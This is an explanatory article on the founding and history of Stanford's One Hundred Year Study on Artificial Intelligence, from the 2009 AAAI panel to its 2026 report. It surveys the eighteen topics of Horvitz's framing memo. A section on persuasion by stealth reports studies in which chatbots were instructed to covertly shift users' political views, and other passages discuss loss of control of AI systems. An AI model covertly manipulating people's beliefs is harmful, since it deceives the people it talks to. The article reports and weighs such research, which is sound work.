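# The founding of Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) in 2014

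## The 2009 AAAI panel, the Horvitzes' gift and the choice of Stanford

The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) is a programme at Stanford University that assesses artificial intelligence (AI) and its effects on people. A new group of experts writes a report about every five years, and the founders intended the reports to continue for at least a century. The computer scientist Eric Horvitz and his wife Mary endowed the study in 2014, and Stanford announced it that December. Horvitz was then managing director of Microsoft Research's laboratory in Redmond, Washington. He had earned a PhD and a medical degree at Stanford and was a past president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI).

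### The Asilomar study

The idea for AI100 came out of a panel that Horvitz convened while he was president of AAAI, from 2007 to 2009. He commissioned the Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures in 2008 and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. It is also called the Asilomar study, after the conference centre in Pacific Grove, California, where the members held their final meeting on 21 and 22 February 2009. AAAI lists twenty-five members, including the two chairs, nearly all of them AI researchers. Among them were Barbara Grosz of Harvard, who later led AI100's first committee, and Peter Stone of the University of Texas at Austin, who led its first report. Grosz and Stone (2018) recalled in *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence and Its Impact* that Horvitz had intended the panel largely for reflection within the field.

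AAAI asked the panel to consider what AI might achieve and when, including the possibility that machines would match or surpass human abilities, and how this would affect society, the law and the economy. It also asked the panel to respond to fears about loss of control, meaning that people could no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system that acts against their wishes.

Those fears rest on two ideas, superintelligence and an intelligence explosion. A superintelligence is a machine intelligence far beyond human ability in nearly every field. An intelligence explosion is a hypothesised runaway process in which AI systems improve themselves or their successors ever faster. In its charge, AAAI pointed to the statistician I. J. Good, who reasoned that because designing machines takes intelligence, a machine that did it better than people could build a better designer, which could build a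 better one again. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge later wrote of an AI "singularity" along the same lines. An explosion would be a fast route to superintelligence, but slow and steady improvement might also lead there.

The members split into three subgroups and worked by email and telephone for several months before they met. Milind Tambe chaired the subgroup on short-term disruptive advances, David McAllester chaired the one on the pace of AI and on long-term concerns and control, and David Waltz chaired the one on ethics and law. Horvitz and Selman (2009) summarised the results that August in an interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*.

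Horvitz and Selman reported that the panel was sceptical overall about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and any large-scale loss of control. McAllester's subgroup thought that the public, novelists and futurists dwelt on radical outcomes and overlooked nearer problems, and it suggested that researchers explain to outsiders how unlikely the radical outcomes were. Panel members still wanted more research on how to understand and verify what complex systems will do, so that there would be fewer surprises. Some also wanted technical work to define "intelligence explosion" better and describe its possible forms, hoping to learn how likely and how dangerous each would be.

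These recommendations are slightly at odds. Researchers who still need to work out what an intelligence explosion would be have little basis for reassuring the public about it. Horvitz and Selman gave no probabilities or count of opinions, and they did not explain why the members were comfortable, although the subgroup wanted researchers to share their reasons. Their summary is good evidence of what a group of eminent AI researchers believed in 2009, but it does little to show whether they were right.

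The panel's proposals for the near term were more specific. Tambe's subgroup asked for research on using AI to protect privacy, on machines that can explain their reasoning and uncertainty, and on smooth handovers between automated systems and people. It also foresaw malware that would learn about its victims over long periods and then secretly act against them. The chairs knew of no such malware, but the subgroup wanted work on defenses to start before anyone built it. Waltz's subgroup considered liability when an autonomous system causes harm in ways nobody foresaw, and high-stakes decisions such as medical treatment or the targeting of weapons. It also asked how people are affected by dealing with machines that appear to care for them but feel nothing. Five years later, Horvitz included most of these subjects in his plan for AI100.

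Horvitz (2016) and Grosz later described the panel in separate sets of slides, both titled *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*. Horvitz recorded that the members differed over how much to worry about superintelligence and that they saw value in repeating the exercise. Grosz reported a "clear value" in repetition and differences of opinion among AI researchers about loss of control and about utopian or dystopian futures. The 2009 interim report does not recommend repeating the study, and its closest sign of disagreement is that only "some panelists" asked for work on intelligence explosions. By the time of the slides, Horvitz and Grosz were running the repetition themselves, and hindsight may have sharpened their memories. Grosz's example of a technical surprise that might bring a jump in capabilities was deep learning, the use of many-layered neural networks, which also fits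 2015 better than 2009. Still, both had served on the panel, and a few members could have worried even if the group was sceptical overall.

The chairs had picked Asilomar partly because molecular biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss the risks of recombinant DNA, soon after a moratorium had halted research on it. Horvitz and Selman wanted to show the same sense of responsibility and hoped for a report as crisp and readable as the biologists' had been. But they stressed that the biologists had faced a sudden new power to alter genes, whereas AI had progressed gracefully and, as its own researchers admitted, somewhat disappointingly. Selman wrote in *Intelligence Explosion* a few years later that the members generally felt developments needed careful study but no immediate action, and that they found the warnings, which came from outside the field, too alarmist.

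The panel's final report seems never to have appeared. Several members presented highlights to their colleagues in Pasadena on 15 July 2009, at a session that IJCAI (2009), the field's main international conference, had invited. In August the chairs wrote that the final report was still to come. Horvitz and Selman (2012) republished only the interim version, *Interim Report from the Panel Chairs*, in a book on the singularity, and AAAI's page on the panel has no later one. The book included a commentary on the report, whose writer put most faith in two safeguards: better tools for people and machines to work together, and continued discussion. The panel was poorly placed to continue the discussion because its members were volunteers and it owed its existence to one president's term.

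### From the panel to a proposal

In *Reflections and Framing* (2014), the memo that laid out the plan for AI100 and proposed eighteen topics for it, Horvitz explained that many of the questions the panel had raised would be hard to address in a single setting. He wanted a long-term programme with a growing archive, so that each group of experts could build on what earlier groups had written. Such a programme would also allow later groups to check earlier forecasts.

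Worry about dangerous machines was a small part of Horvitz's case for the study. He complained in the memo that useful AI methods were slow to reach hospitals, schools and roads, and that the delay wasted money and led to deaths. He expected these missed opportunities to keep outweighing the concerns some people had raised about AI. The study he proposed would examine benefits and harms together, over the short and long term, including speculation about systems that people might be unable to control.

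Opinion in the field shifted in the five years between the Asilomar meeting and the proposal. Selman wrote that a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds because progress seemed to be speeding up dramatically. The main reason he gave was that machine perception had finally begun to work. In AI100's first report, the Study Panel traced the idea of a recurring study both to the impact of the Asilomar meeting and to AI products that had started to enter daily life (AI100, 2016). Horvitz's memo put more weight on the questions left open in 2009. The two explanations are broadly compatible, since the 2009 panel left Horvitz with questions that the following years made look more pressing.

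Early in 2014 Horvitz took his proposal for a hundred-year programme to colleagues at Stanford. The university accepted it in June, after what he called a great deal of discussion and reflection. The statement of the gift's purpose dates from July, and the public announcement came in mid-December.

Accounts differ slightly on how much of the idea came from Stanford's president, the computer scientist John Hennessy. Stanford credited him in its press release with helping to initiate the project. Reporters at the student newspaper, The Stanford Daily, first wrote that Horvitz and Hennessy had thought of it together, but later corrected this. In the corrected article, *Stanford to host 100-year-long Artificial Intelligence study* (2015), which agrees with the memo, Horvitz brought the idea to Hennessy, whom he knew as a colleague, and found him supportive.

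### Why a university, and why Stanford

Horvitz wrote that he had "converged on" a university as the most stable and nurturing host, which suggests that he had considered others, though he named none. AAAI, which had sponsored the 2009 panel, was a possible host, but it is a membership society whose presidents change every two years. A company can drop a research programme whenever its priorities change, and Microsoft would also have been judging its own products.

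Russ Altman, a Stanford professor of bioengineering and computer science who became AI100's first faculty director, made the argument more fully in Stanford's release, reproduced in domain-b's *Stanford to host 100-year study on artificial intelligence* (2015). He argued that nobody can tell what AI will mean in fifty or seventy years, or how to study it then, so a founder cannot choose the right experts or methods in advance. But a founder can choose a host that will probably still exist and be working on whatever turns out to matter. Altman thought Stanford "a pretty good bet" on both counts.

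It is reasonable to expect Stanford to last for the study's hundred years, though the university opened only in 1891 and was itself not much older than that in 2014. Keeping the study going is harder, because many university institutes and programmes close when the people who cared about them retire or the money runs out. Horvitz's safeguards against this were the endowment and a committee with rotating members. The first decade has supported Altman's view. Stanford now runs AI100 from its Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence, which opened in 2019, five years after the study was founded.

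In the memo, Horvitz gave academic reasons for choosing Stanford. The university had long been a leading centre of AI research, and it was strong in the related fields of decision science (the study of how to choose well under uncertainty), operations research and biomedical informatics. It also had very strong programmes in ethics, philosophy, psychology, law, medicine and neuroscience, and he expected a study of AI's long-term future to need them.

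Many universities could offer a good part of that list, and personal ties surely helped decide the choice. Stanford acknowledged this in its release, which mentioned a variety of reasons but spelled out only Horvitz's background. Altman had studied computer science and medicine there with him in the late 1980s. The neighbouring subjects in the memo also match Horvitz's education rather closely. His doctoral advisers were Ronald Howard, a founder of decision analysis, George Dantzig, a founder of operations research, Edward Shortliffe, a pioneer of medical AI, and the philosopher Patrick Suppes. He knew from experience that a student at Stanford could combine these fields. That is a real qualification for hosting such a study, but a graduate is also likely to notice it at his own university sooner than at another.

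Explaining why he accepted, Hennessy called AI one of the most profound undertakings in science and said it would affect every aspect of human life. Given Stanford's pioneering role in the field and its habit of working across disciplines, he said, "we feel obliged and qualified to host a conversation" about what AI would mean for later generations. With the word "obliged," Hennessy was suggesting that a university which had helped create the technology owed the public some account of its consequences. The chairs of the 2009 panel had similarly spoken of the social responsibility of scientists.

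### The gift

Eric and Mary Horvitz funded AI100 personally. In its release, Stanford described AI100 as a private philanthropic initiative and did not list Microsoft as a donor. GeekWire still named the couple's gift as the funding when it covered AI100's second report in 2021.

According to the July 2014 statement that Horvitz quoted in his 2016 slides, the gift was meant to support a "longitudinal study of influences of AI advances on people and society", meaning one that returns to the same subject over time. The statement calls for periodic studies of developments, trends, futures and possible disruptions, and for assessments, recommendations and guidance on what to do in advance. It doesn't specify how often the studies should take place or which topics they should cover. The five-year interval and the eighteen topics come from the memo, and Horvitz offered the topics only as a sampling.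 The full gift agreement may contain more conditions, but this wording requires Stanford to keep studying AI's influence on people and lets it decide how.

The size of the gift seems never to have been published. No figure appears in Stanford's release, Horvitz's memo or the press reports of the launch. Horvitz said at the launch that the gift was enough to pay for the study for a century, and that it might grow. In his 2016 slides he wrote that AI100 was "endowed to continue for as long as Stanford exists".

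An endowment is a gift that the recipient invests and keeps, spending only a yearly payout. At a hypothetical payout of 5 percent, each $1 million yields $50,000 a year, or $250,000 over a five-year cycle. If the investments earn 5 percent after inflation, the fund keeps its purchasing power and can pay out forever. If they earn only 4 percent and the university still pays out 5, the fund's purchasing power shrinks by about 1 percent a year. After a hundred years, a little over a third of it is left, which could still fund a much smaller study.

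The same arithmetic shows that Horvitz's two descriptions are closer than they sound. If *P* is the yearly budget in today's money and *r* is the return after inflation, a fund that pays *P* forever needs *P*/*r* at the start, while a fund that pays *P* for *n* years and then runs out needs (*P*/*r*) × (1 − (1 + *r*)^−*n*). With a budget of $50,000 and a return of 5 percent, the permanent fund needs $1 million and the hundred-year fund needs about $992,000. At 3 percent, the figures are roughly $1.67 million and $1.58 million. The difference is small because payments more than a century away add little to the sum needed today. These figures are illustrative and are not estimates of the Horvitzes' gift.

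The endowment also meant that Horvitz could not stop paying if he disliked a report, as he could have if AI100 had relied on yearly grants from him. He still received an ex officio seat on the Standing Committee, which oversees AI100, chooses its questions and recruits the writers for each report. This gave a senior executive of a large AI developer a lasting voice in a study of what AI does to society. However, few donors could have known the subject as well, and he was one of seven members on a committee that Grosz chaired. The founding documents do not show how far his seat affected the reports, which would have to be judged from the reports themselves.

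### The announcement in December 2014

The news reached most people through the *New York Times*, which printed John Markoff's story on 16 December. A blogger at the City University of New York reproduced long extracts from it in *Microsoft Executive to Fund Study to Examine Effects of Artificial Intelligence!*. Markoff wrote that the Asilomar group had found the advances in AI largely positive in 2009, but that after recent progress in computer vision, speech recognition and robotics, scientists were increasingly concerned about lost jobs, robotic warfare and easier surveillance. He quoted Sebastian Thrun, who had led the development of Google's self-driving car and had sat on the 2009 panel. Thrun now thought that AI was "taking over" and that humans were less and less in charge. Horvitz told the paper that he was unconvinced by the warnings about superintelligent machines but thought that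 scientists should still address them.

Stanford's release was more cheerful. Horvitz said he was very optimistic and that, because nobody could foresee all the opportunities and problems, "we need to create an enduring process". Several members of the new committee hoped to correct public beliefs about AI. Yoav Shoham of Stanford spoke of uninformed and misguided perceptions, and Grosz wanted to move the discussion away from the extremes. Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon, who had also served on the 2009 panel, assumed that progress would continue because so many organisations were driving it, and saw AI100 as a chance for society to choose its path. The trade press covered the story in early January, and Campus Technology's *New Stanford AI Study To Last 100 Years* (2015) repeated the remarks by Hennessy and Altman. Pamela McCorduck, an author who had followed AI for more than fifty years,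 told The Stanford Daily that AI100 was as important to her as the first program that anyone could say was thinking.

In its release, Stanford listed automation, national security, psychology, ethics, law, privacy and democracy among the subjects to study, but did not mention superintelligence or loss of control. Readers could find out whether the study would cover those two only from Markoff's story or the memo, in which Horvitz had given loss of control its own entry.

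## How the study was set up to run for a century, and how it has run so far

The endowment could pay for a century of reports. In the memo, Horvitz made a Standing Committee with rotating membership responsible for commissioning them, including those due long after the founders had died. Every five years the committee recruits a separate group of experts, the Study Panel, and may set terms of reference to narrow its subject. The panel works for about a year, then publishes a report and presents it in public. The committee takes the findings to the people and organisations that could use them, and keeps meeting and advising between reports. A faculty director at Stanford oversees the administration and the programme.

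Horvitz also planned a public digital archive at Stanford for the reports, the deliberations behind them and related material. The deliberations are worth keeping because a report contains what the whole panel could agree on, and later readers may want to know who disagreed. There was some disagreement in both studies, as the first panel thanked Grosz for mediating between "two large, very passionate committees", and the second thanked Stone for settling differences of opinion. Stanford's digital repository now has an entry for AI100, with Altman as the contact.

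### Staggered terms and the first committee

Grosz in 2015 and Horvitz in 2016 both presented a "syncopated timeline", in which committees and panels turn over at different times. Neither gave the reason on the slides, but it is fairly clear that staggered terms prevent a new cycle from starting with nobody who worked on the last report. The people who commissioned a report are still there to publicise it, and some stay to brief the next panel.

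Grosz chaired the first committee, and the other six members were Altman, Horvitz, Shoham, Mitchell, Alan Mackworth of the University of British Columbia and Deirdre Mulligan of the University of California, Berkeley. Shoham and Mulligan left in 2017, Mackworth and Mitchell in 2018 and Horvitz in 2019. Grosz and Altman were still serving in 2021, and by then the committee had grown to thirteen members.

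Several of the committee's new members had written the first report. Stone, who had chaired that report's panel, went on to chair the committee, and Tambe and the economist Erik Brynjolfsson also joined it. The present chair, Sheila McIlraith of the University of Toronto, served alongside both Grosz and Stone. The handovers have worked so far, but they have all been between people who knew each other, and AI100 has not yet passed to people who never met its founders.

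Nobody seems to have objected in print to the donor's seat on the committee. Horvitz gave it up about a year before the second panel began work, although one of his ideas shaped that panel's questions. Employees of AI companies have also helped write the reports. The first panel included Ece Kamar of Microsoft Research and Astro Teller of X, Google's sister company, and the second included Craig Boutilier of Google. In the preface to AI100's *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms* (2021), the committee presented this "insider's" perspective as one of two features that made the study unique. Insiders know the technology well, but they are judging their own field and may share its blind spots.

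### A hurried first report

Grosz and Stone described the difficulties of the first cycle in *Communications of the ACM*, a computing magazine. When AI100 started in December 2014, the committee expected to have several years to choose a subject and bring in scholars from the social sciences and humanities. Within months, AI was attracting so much public interest that the members gave up this plan. They wrote the panel's charge, or instructions, in the summer of 2015 and recruited a panel of seventeen, including Stone as chair, which started work that autumn.

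The panel had no earlier report to use as a model. Its members chose topics in online brainstorming sessions, drafted sections during one full day at the AAAI conference in February 2016, and chose their main messages at a second meeting in July. AI100 published the report, *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016), on 1 September.

Grosz and Stone admitted that the rush had left the panel less varied in geography and discipline than they wanted, which some readers had noticed. Fourteen of the seventeen members worked in the United States. The committee had considered a survey of AI's subfields, or a close study of one technology or area of application. It chose instead to focus on daily life in a typical North American city up to 2030, partly because the panel did not have time to cover cities around the world adequately. The panel then selected eight areas, such as transport and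 healthcare, and examined the previous fifteen years and the next fifteen in each. Military AI, one of Horvitz's eighteen topics, was outside the panel's charge.

The panel wrote for the general public, industry, governments and AI researchers. It put an executive summary and a five-page overview before the detailed chapters so that readers could choose how much detail to read.

### The standing questions

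The first report's focus on North American cities made it a poor starting point for a series. If the next panel had studied, say, hospitals in Asia, it would have been hard to tell whether its conclusions differed because AI had changed or because the subject had. In its charge to the second panel, the committee therefore proposed twelve standing questions about AI's advances, opportunities, dangers and effects on society, which later panels could answer again. The committee credited Horvitz with the underlying idea, that it takes at least two points to define a line. Because the first panel had not worked from these questions, the committee also asked the second to annotate the 2016 report, marking what had changed and what had stayed the same.

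The charge contained two further questions, which came from workshops held in 2019. The committee organised the workshops in response to criticism of the first report and chose them from more than a hundred proposals. One dealt with predicting human behaviour, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan, and the other with using AI in caring for people. The news site AIhub (2021), reporting on a panel discussion about AI100, wrote that the workshops brought together academics, start-ups, care-givers, and people who had built high-stakes AI systems and knew what it took to maintain them.

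Michael Littman of Brown University chaired the second panel, which again had seventeen members. The panel started work in autumn 2020 and never met in person because of the pandemic. AIhub's *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) 2021 report released* (2021) announced the panel's report on 16 September 2021.

The third report, *AI Goes Mainstream*, was published on 10 November 2026. *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Michael Wooldridge of the University of Oxford chaired the panel of twelve. *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) explained that the panel answered the twelve standing questions and compared developments since 2021 with the previous panel's assessments. This gave AI100 two sets of answers to the same questions for the first time. The panel also added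 two "deep dives" on particular subjects.

These comparisons need some care because the answers are essays by mostly different people. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales sat on both panels, but the chair and at least half of the other members in 2026 were new. A more pessimistic answer could mean that AI's effects had worsened or that the committee had recruited a more pessimistic panel.

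The panels have become more international, as Grosz and Stone had hoped. At least five of the twelve members in 2026 worked outside the United States, compared with three of seventeen in 2016. Three of the five worked in Germany, according to Informationsdienst Wissenschaft's *AI100 Langzeitstudie untersucht, wie sich KI entwickelt hat* (2026). The panel's findings were discussed at a public event in Bonn and a seminar at Stanford.

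AI100's administrative home has also changed. *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms*, Stanford University's notice for a talk by Littman on the second report, described AI100 as "administered out of Stanford University". Its home is now the university's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), where Altman is an associate director. Through these changes and a pandemic, AI100 has kept to its timetable, with the second and third reports each appearing within two months of the five-year mark.

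### Is five years too long?

The 2026 panel raised an objection to the study's timetable, writing, "This report will be out of date by the time you read it."

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures their progress by "time horizon", the time a skilled person would need for a task that a model completes on half of its attempts. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR found that this horizon doubles about every 3.6 months on a set of largely software tasks. At that pace, it would double about 16.7 times in one five-year AI100 cycle, growing by a factor of roughly 100,000.

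That figure is hard to take literally as a forecast. The best public models now reach horizons of up to 27 hours, and 100,000 times as much would be more than a thousand years of full-time work. Either the trend or the measure would probably break down first. But the present pace is a problem even over the year or so that a Study Panel needs to write its report, because the horizon would grow about tenfold in that time. More frequent reports would shorten the wait between them, but each one would still be partly out of date by the time the panel finished it.

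After its first report, AI100 began the AI Index, a yearly collection of data on AI research, technical progress and effects on society. The index first appeared in December 2017, with Shoham as founding director. By 2021 it had become an independent initiative at HAI, though *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (Zhang, Mishra and colleagues, 2021) still noted that it was conceived within AI100. The Standing Committee drew on the index when it wrote the charge for the second panel.

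The index has recorded change sooner than AI100's own reports. In the introduction to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the editors wrote that the previous year's edition had documented AI's arrival "as a mainstream force". AI100's panel made much the same point in the title of its report in November 2026, more than a year after that edition. But the yearly index also has trouble keeping up. In its chapter on technical performance, Stanford HAI warned that progress is outpacing the tests designed to measure it.

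One argument for a slower study is that AI100 is mainly about people and institutions, which usually change more slowly than software. Horvitz complained in 2014 about how long hospitals and schools took to adopt useful AI. The argument is weaker now, because the index's editors found that generative AI reached mass adoption faster than the personal computer or the internet.

A better argument for long gaps is that they expose bad forecasts. Stanford HAI's *AI Goes Mainstream* (2026), the notice for Wooldridge's seminar, said the seminar would revisit the 2021 panel's predictions and cover why insiders in the field had underestimated how far scaling (building models with ever more data and computing power) would go. An annual panel could have raised its expectations a little each year without having to explain a large mistake. The panel due in 2031 will be able to check even older forecasts,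 the ones the first report made for 2030.

This makes the five-year cycle useful for learning how well experts foresee AI, but much less useful for giving timely advice, which was also part of the study's purpose. For four years after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, AI100's latest report was one its panel had finished before the release. Horvitz's plan had given the committee a continuing role between reports, and some of its members tried to fill the gap. In *Now, Later, and Lasting*, Horvitz, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) wrote as a founder and leaders of AI100 and offered ten priorities for AI research, policy and practice. However, only four people made these recommendations, and no full panel had updated the answers to the standing questions.

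The statement of the gift's purpose sets no interval between reports, so the committee could ask each outgoing panel to revise a few of its answers every year until the next panel reports. This would still allow the long-term comparison.

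## The eighteen topics in Horvitz's framing memo

The Standing Committee can change AI100's subjects as well as its timetable. Horvitz listed eighteen topics in the memo as "a sampling" and left the choice to the committee and the Study Panels. He told The Stanford Daily in January 2015 that the topics were only part of an initial framing and might change over time. In the copy of the memo on Microsoft's website, he also allowed the committee to call special studies between the five-year reports, so an unexpected subject would not have to wait for the next report.

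Horvitz wanted the topics to lead to action. He told the newspaper that the aim was to be "ahead of the wave" by giving guidance, suggesting research and making recommendations to government advisory bodies. Fourteen of the eighteen entries contain direct questions, several of them about what people could do in advance. The other four describe a problem or an opportunity. Horvitz listed the topics without dividing them, but they fall fairly naturally into five groups.

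| Group | Topic | Main question |
|---|---|---|
| Technology and its use | Technical trends and surprises | What will AI be able to do, what might surprise us, and how good were past predictions? |
| | Key opportunities | Where could AI do most good, in fields such as education, health care, science and government? |
| | Delays | How can useful methods come into practice faster? |
| | Collaborations with machines | How can people and machines share a task, or hand over control, without accidents? |
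| | Human cognition | How can machines make up for forgetfulness, distraction and poor judgement? |
| Society | Privacy | What can protect people from unwanted inferences about them? |
| | Democracy and freedom | What are the dangers of systems optimised to change people's beliefs and votes? |
| | Law | Which laws need revising, and who is liable for what an autonomous system does? |
| | Ethics | Which uses of AI are wrong, and what problems come with machines that seem human? |
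| | Economics | How will AI change jobs, the distribution of work and the running of markets? |
| Conflict and crime | Warfare | What autonomous weapons might competition produce, and what agreements could govern them? |
| | Criminal uses | What malicious software might people build, and how can others thwart it in advance? |
| Safety | Safety and autonomy | How can designers ensure safe behaviour in situations they did not foresee? |
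| | Loss of control | Could people lose control of AI systems, and what would make that less likely? |
| Minds and public understanding | Psychology | How will people respond to intelligent machines, and will their sense of who they are change? |
| | Communication and outreach | What do non-experts understand about AI, and what are the risks if they understand it poorly? |
| | Neuroscience | What can brain research and AI learn from each other? |
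| | Philosophy of mind | Could machines be conscious? |

Some entries are more specific than these summaries suggest. On privacy, Horvitz asked what machines could infer about people's health, beliefs, weaknesses or future actions. This problem differs from data collection because a company may infer something its customer never told anyone. He wondered whether light regulation could require companies to disclose such inferences.

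On collaboration, Horvitz pointed to China Airlines flight 006, a jumbo jet that fell about 30,000 feet over the Pacific in 1985. Its autopilot had been compensating for a failed engine, and the plane rolled and dived when the captain switched the autopilot off. Like the 2009 panel, Horvitz wanted research on smoother handovers. On education, he told The Stanford Daily that tutoring software might model how each student thinks and adapt its lessons accordingly.

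The entries on minds are largely about gaps in knowledge. Horvitz suggested using "Wizard of Oz" experiments, in which a hidden person plays the machine's part, to study how people would react to machines that no one could build yet. He thought that calling AI "brain-inspired" was usually an exaggeration, because scientists understood so little about how the brain computes. Deep learning, the approach behind nearly all of the field's later progress, appears in the memo only here, as an example of AI described in this way. In the entry on philosophy, he raised the possibility of conscious machines but did not discuss how people ought to treat them.

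### Delay in health care

Horvitz ranked the topics against each other only once, when he predicted that delays and missed opportunities would probably continue to outweigh the concerns about AI. He gave no figures for either.

Whether he was right depends heavily on which concerns one counts. Suppose slow adoption causes 10,000 deaths a year worldwide. A catastrophe that killed all eight billion people would cause more expected deaths than this if its yearly probability were above one in 800,000. Horvitz's ranking is therefore hard to accept if one gives extinction even a small chance, and much easier if one worries mainly about privacy or automated trading. But work on one problem rarely interferes directly with work on the other. A hospital can adopt software for reading X-rays without anyone speeding up the development of more general systems.

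Breast screening is a good test of his complaint about slow hospitals, because the disease is common and computers can now do the task well. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (*The Lancet*, 2026), Gommers and colleagues report the full results of a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to either AI-supported reading or the usual reading by two radiologists. Radiologists using AI detected 80.5 percent of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8 percent for the usual method, with no more false alarms. Earlier results from the trial had shown a 44 percent cut in the radiologists' reading workload (ecancer, 2026).

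These figures support Horvitz's view that AI could make health care both better and cheaper. They are weaker evidence about deaths. Cancers diagnosed between screenings, which tend to be more dangerous, were 12 percent less common in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The trial also shows why some delay is worthwhile. Cancers between screenings are found only over the following months and years, so the researchers had to wait for them. American clinics had waited less before adopting an earlier generation of software for marking suspicious areas on mammograms, and most were using it by the time Horvitz wrote. Lehman and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, found that the software did not improve accuracy. Patients will sometimes die because a hospital waits for good evidence,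 but also because it spends its money on a tool that doesn't work.

Health services have begun to use the newer tools routinely, though unevenly. The Copenhagen region started using AI in its screening programme in late 2021, before the Swedish results existed. In February 2025, the British government was still preparing a trial with nearly 700,000 women. Some of the delay Horvitz complained about therefore remains, though now partly because health services want their own evidence.

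### Persuasion by stealth

In the entry on democracy, Horvitz mentioned reports that American political campaigns had already used machine learning to influence elections. He asked what would happen to freedom of thought if people could train systems to change how others believe and vote, especially "in a stealthy manner". Chatbots have since made it much easier to test whether systems can change people's beliefs and votes.

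*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports an experiment with 3,160 people. Whenever a certain economic policy came up, the chatbot covertly argued against the user's view of it. Eight weeks of this moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while a single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly moved it by 21 points.

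The second number rules out the simplest explanation for the first, that chatbots are bad at persuading. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, also tested seven models from four developers on 19,145 people and found the models more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), a study of British political issues, between 36 and 42 percent of the effect of a conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o remained a month later. If the 21 points faded at the same rate, about 8 would be left after a month, still far more than eight weeks of stealth achieved.

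It is less clear that secrecy itself made the difference. A chatbot that waits for a subject to come up may get few chances to argue, and it has to argue gently to keep the user from noticing. People who talk to chatbots about politics every day might be easier to persuade. A 1-point shift is also not negligible. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) cites an estimate that campaign advertisements shift vote choice by 0.7 points, an effect too small to distinguish from zero, yet campaigns still pay for them. Someone who controlled a popular chatbot could reach far more people at little extra cost, although a vote is probably harder to change than an opinion on one policy.

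On this evidence, Horvitz's worry about stealth seems less serious than it did in 2014, and open persuasion by machines, which he mentioned only in passing, seems to be the larger problem. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* also offers some reassurance about accidental influence, since it found that models not told to argue for a side had no detectable effect on people's views.

### A machine on the telephone

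Under the topic of ethics, Horvitz asked whether a system that sounds like a person on the telephone should have to say that it is automated. He raised the question again with The Stanford Daily, wondering when the law would require a help line to tell callers that they were talking to a machine.

California's bot law, in force since July 2019, forbids using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. The law applies only online, so it would not protect Horvitz's caller. Since 2024, Utah has required businesses that use generative AI to say so when a customer clearly asks.

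The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, comes closest to what he had imagined. If an AI system deals directly with people, its provider must design it so that they are told it is AI, unless this is obvious from the circumstances. Lawmakers set this duty to start in August 2026, and it is broad enough to cover a voice on a help line. The exception for obvious cases should matter less as synthetic voices improve, because fewer callers will be able to tell that they are talking to AI.

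Such rules would not have helped the people in the persuasion experiment. They presumably knew they were using a chatbot, but they did not know it had been instructed to persuade them. To address that, a law would have to require companies to disclose the instructions they gave the system.

### The memo and the report of 2026

The third Study Panel summed up its report in twelve takeaways, which Smith listed for AIhub. They allow only a rough check of the whole memo against later events, because Horvitz did not present his topics as forecasts, and entries as broad as ethics and economics could cover almost anything.

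Horvitz did well on crime, war and work. The 2026 panel named cybersecurity as a major area of risk for the abuse of AI. Horvitz had repeated the 2009 panel's warning about malware and added that malware might work across devices and experiment to improve its skills. The 2026 panel had a somewhat different concern. According to Constantin, it reported that AI systems had found serious security flaws in code. On warfare, the panel wrote that military AI had gone from speculation to "a transformative force in active conflicts". That slightly overstates the change, because Horvitz had noted in 2014 that weapons had used AI methods for decades. His question about competition leading to more autonomy is still a good one.

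Under economics, Horvitz asked how increasingly capable systems would replace or redistribute human work. The panel answered that AI was already transforming the creative industries, mathematics and software development, which people had believed were beyond its reach. Informationsdienst Wissenschaft gave a longer version of this takeaway, in which the panel compared these fields with journalism, music and retail, and expected the same to happen soon in other fields where people think they are immune. In a separate takeaway on science, which Horvitz had listed as an opportunity, the panel pointed to the 2024 Nobel Prizes in physics and chemistry and said that AI had cut some research from years to months or weeks.

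Two more of the panel's takeaways closely match the memo. The panel wrote that risks that once seemed pure science fiction were now emerging, and Horvitz had listed loss of control as a separate topic. The panel also admitted that few people had predicted, even five years earlier, where AI would be, and it expected the next five years to be just as surprising if the pace continued. Horvitz's first topic included how well experts had predicted AI in the past.

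The memo is much less relevant to how companies now make AI. The panel's first takeaway is that scaling brought the main advances of the past five years, and that shortages of data and computing power are now pushing developers towards models that spend more time reasoning. Horvitz wrote about new competencies and methods, and did not suggest that progress would depend on enormous amounts of hardware. He therefore had no reason to list energy and water, though the panel said that building AI infrastructure was straining both. The panel also feared a financial bubble. Constantin quoted its verdict that "AI is not yet paying its way", which it based on the lack of visible benefits in macroeconomic data or company returns. This is a new version of Horvitz's problem of delay, in which people adopt the technology quickly but the economic gains come slowly.

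Scaling also helps explain why a small number of American and Chinese organisations now dominate the most advanced AI, since few others can afford it. The panel reported international concern about who would own these systems and have access to them. Horvitz did not mention companies in the memo. There were already signs of concentration, such as Google's purchase of DeepMind in January 2014, and an author from outside the industry might have been quicker to ask who would own the technology. He also did not foresee the panel's complaint that governance is fragmented and that states increasingly treat AI as a matter of national security. His entry on law was mainly about liability, though he asked about international conventions on weapons.

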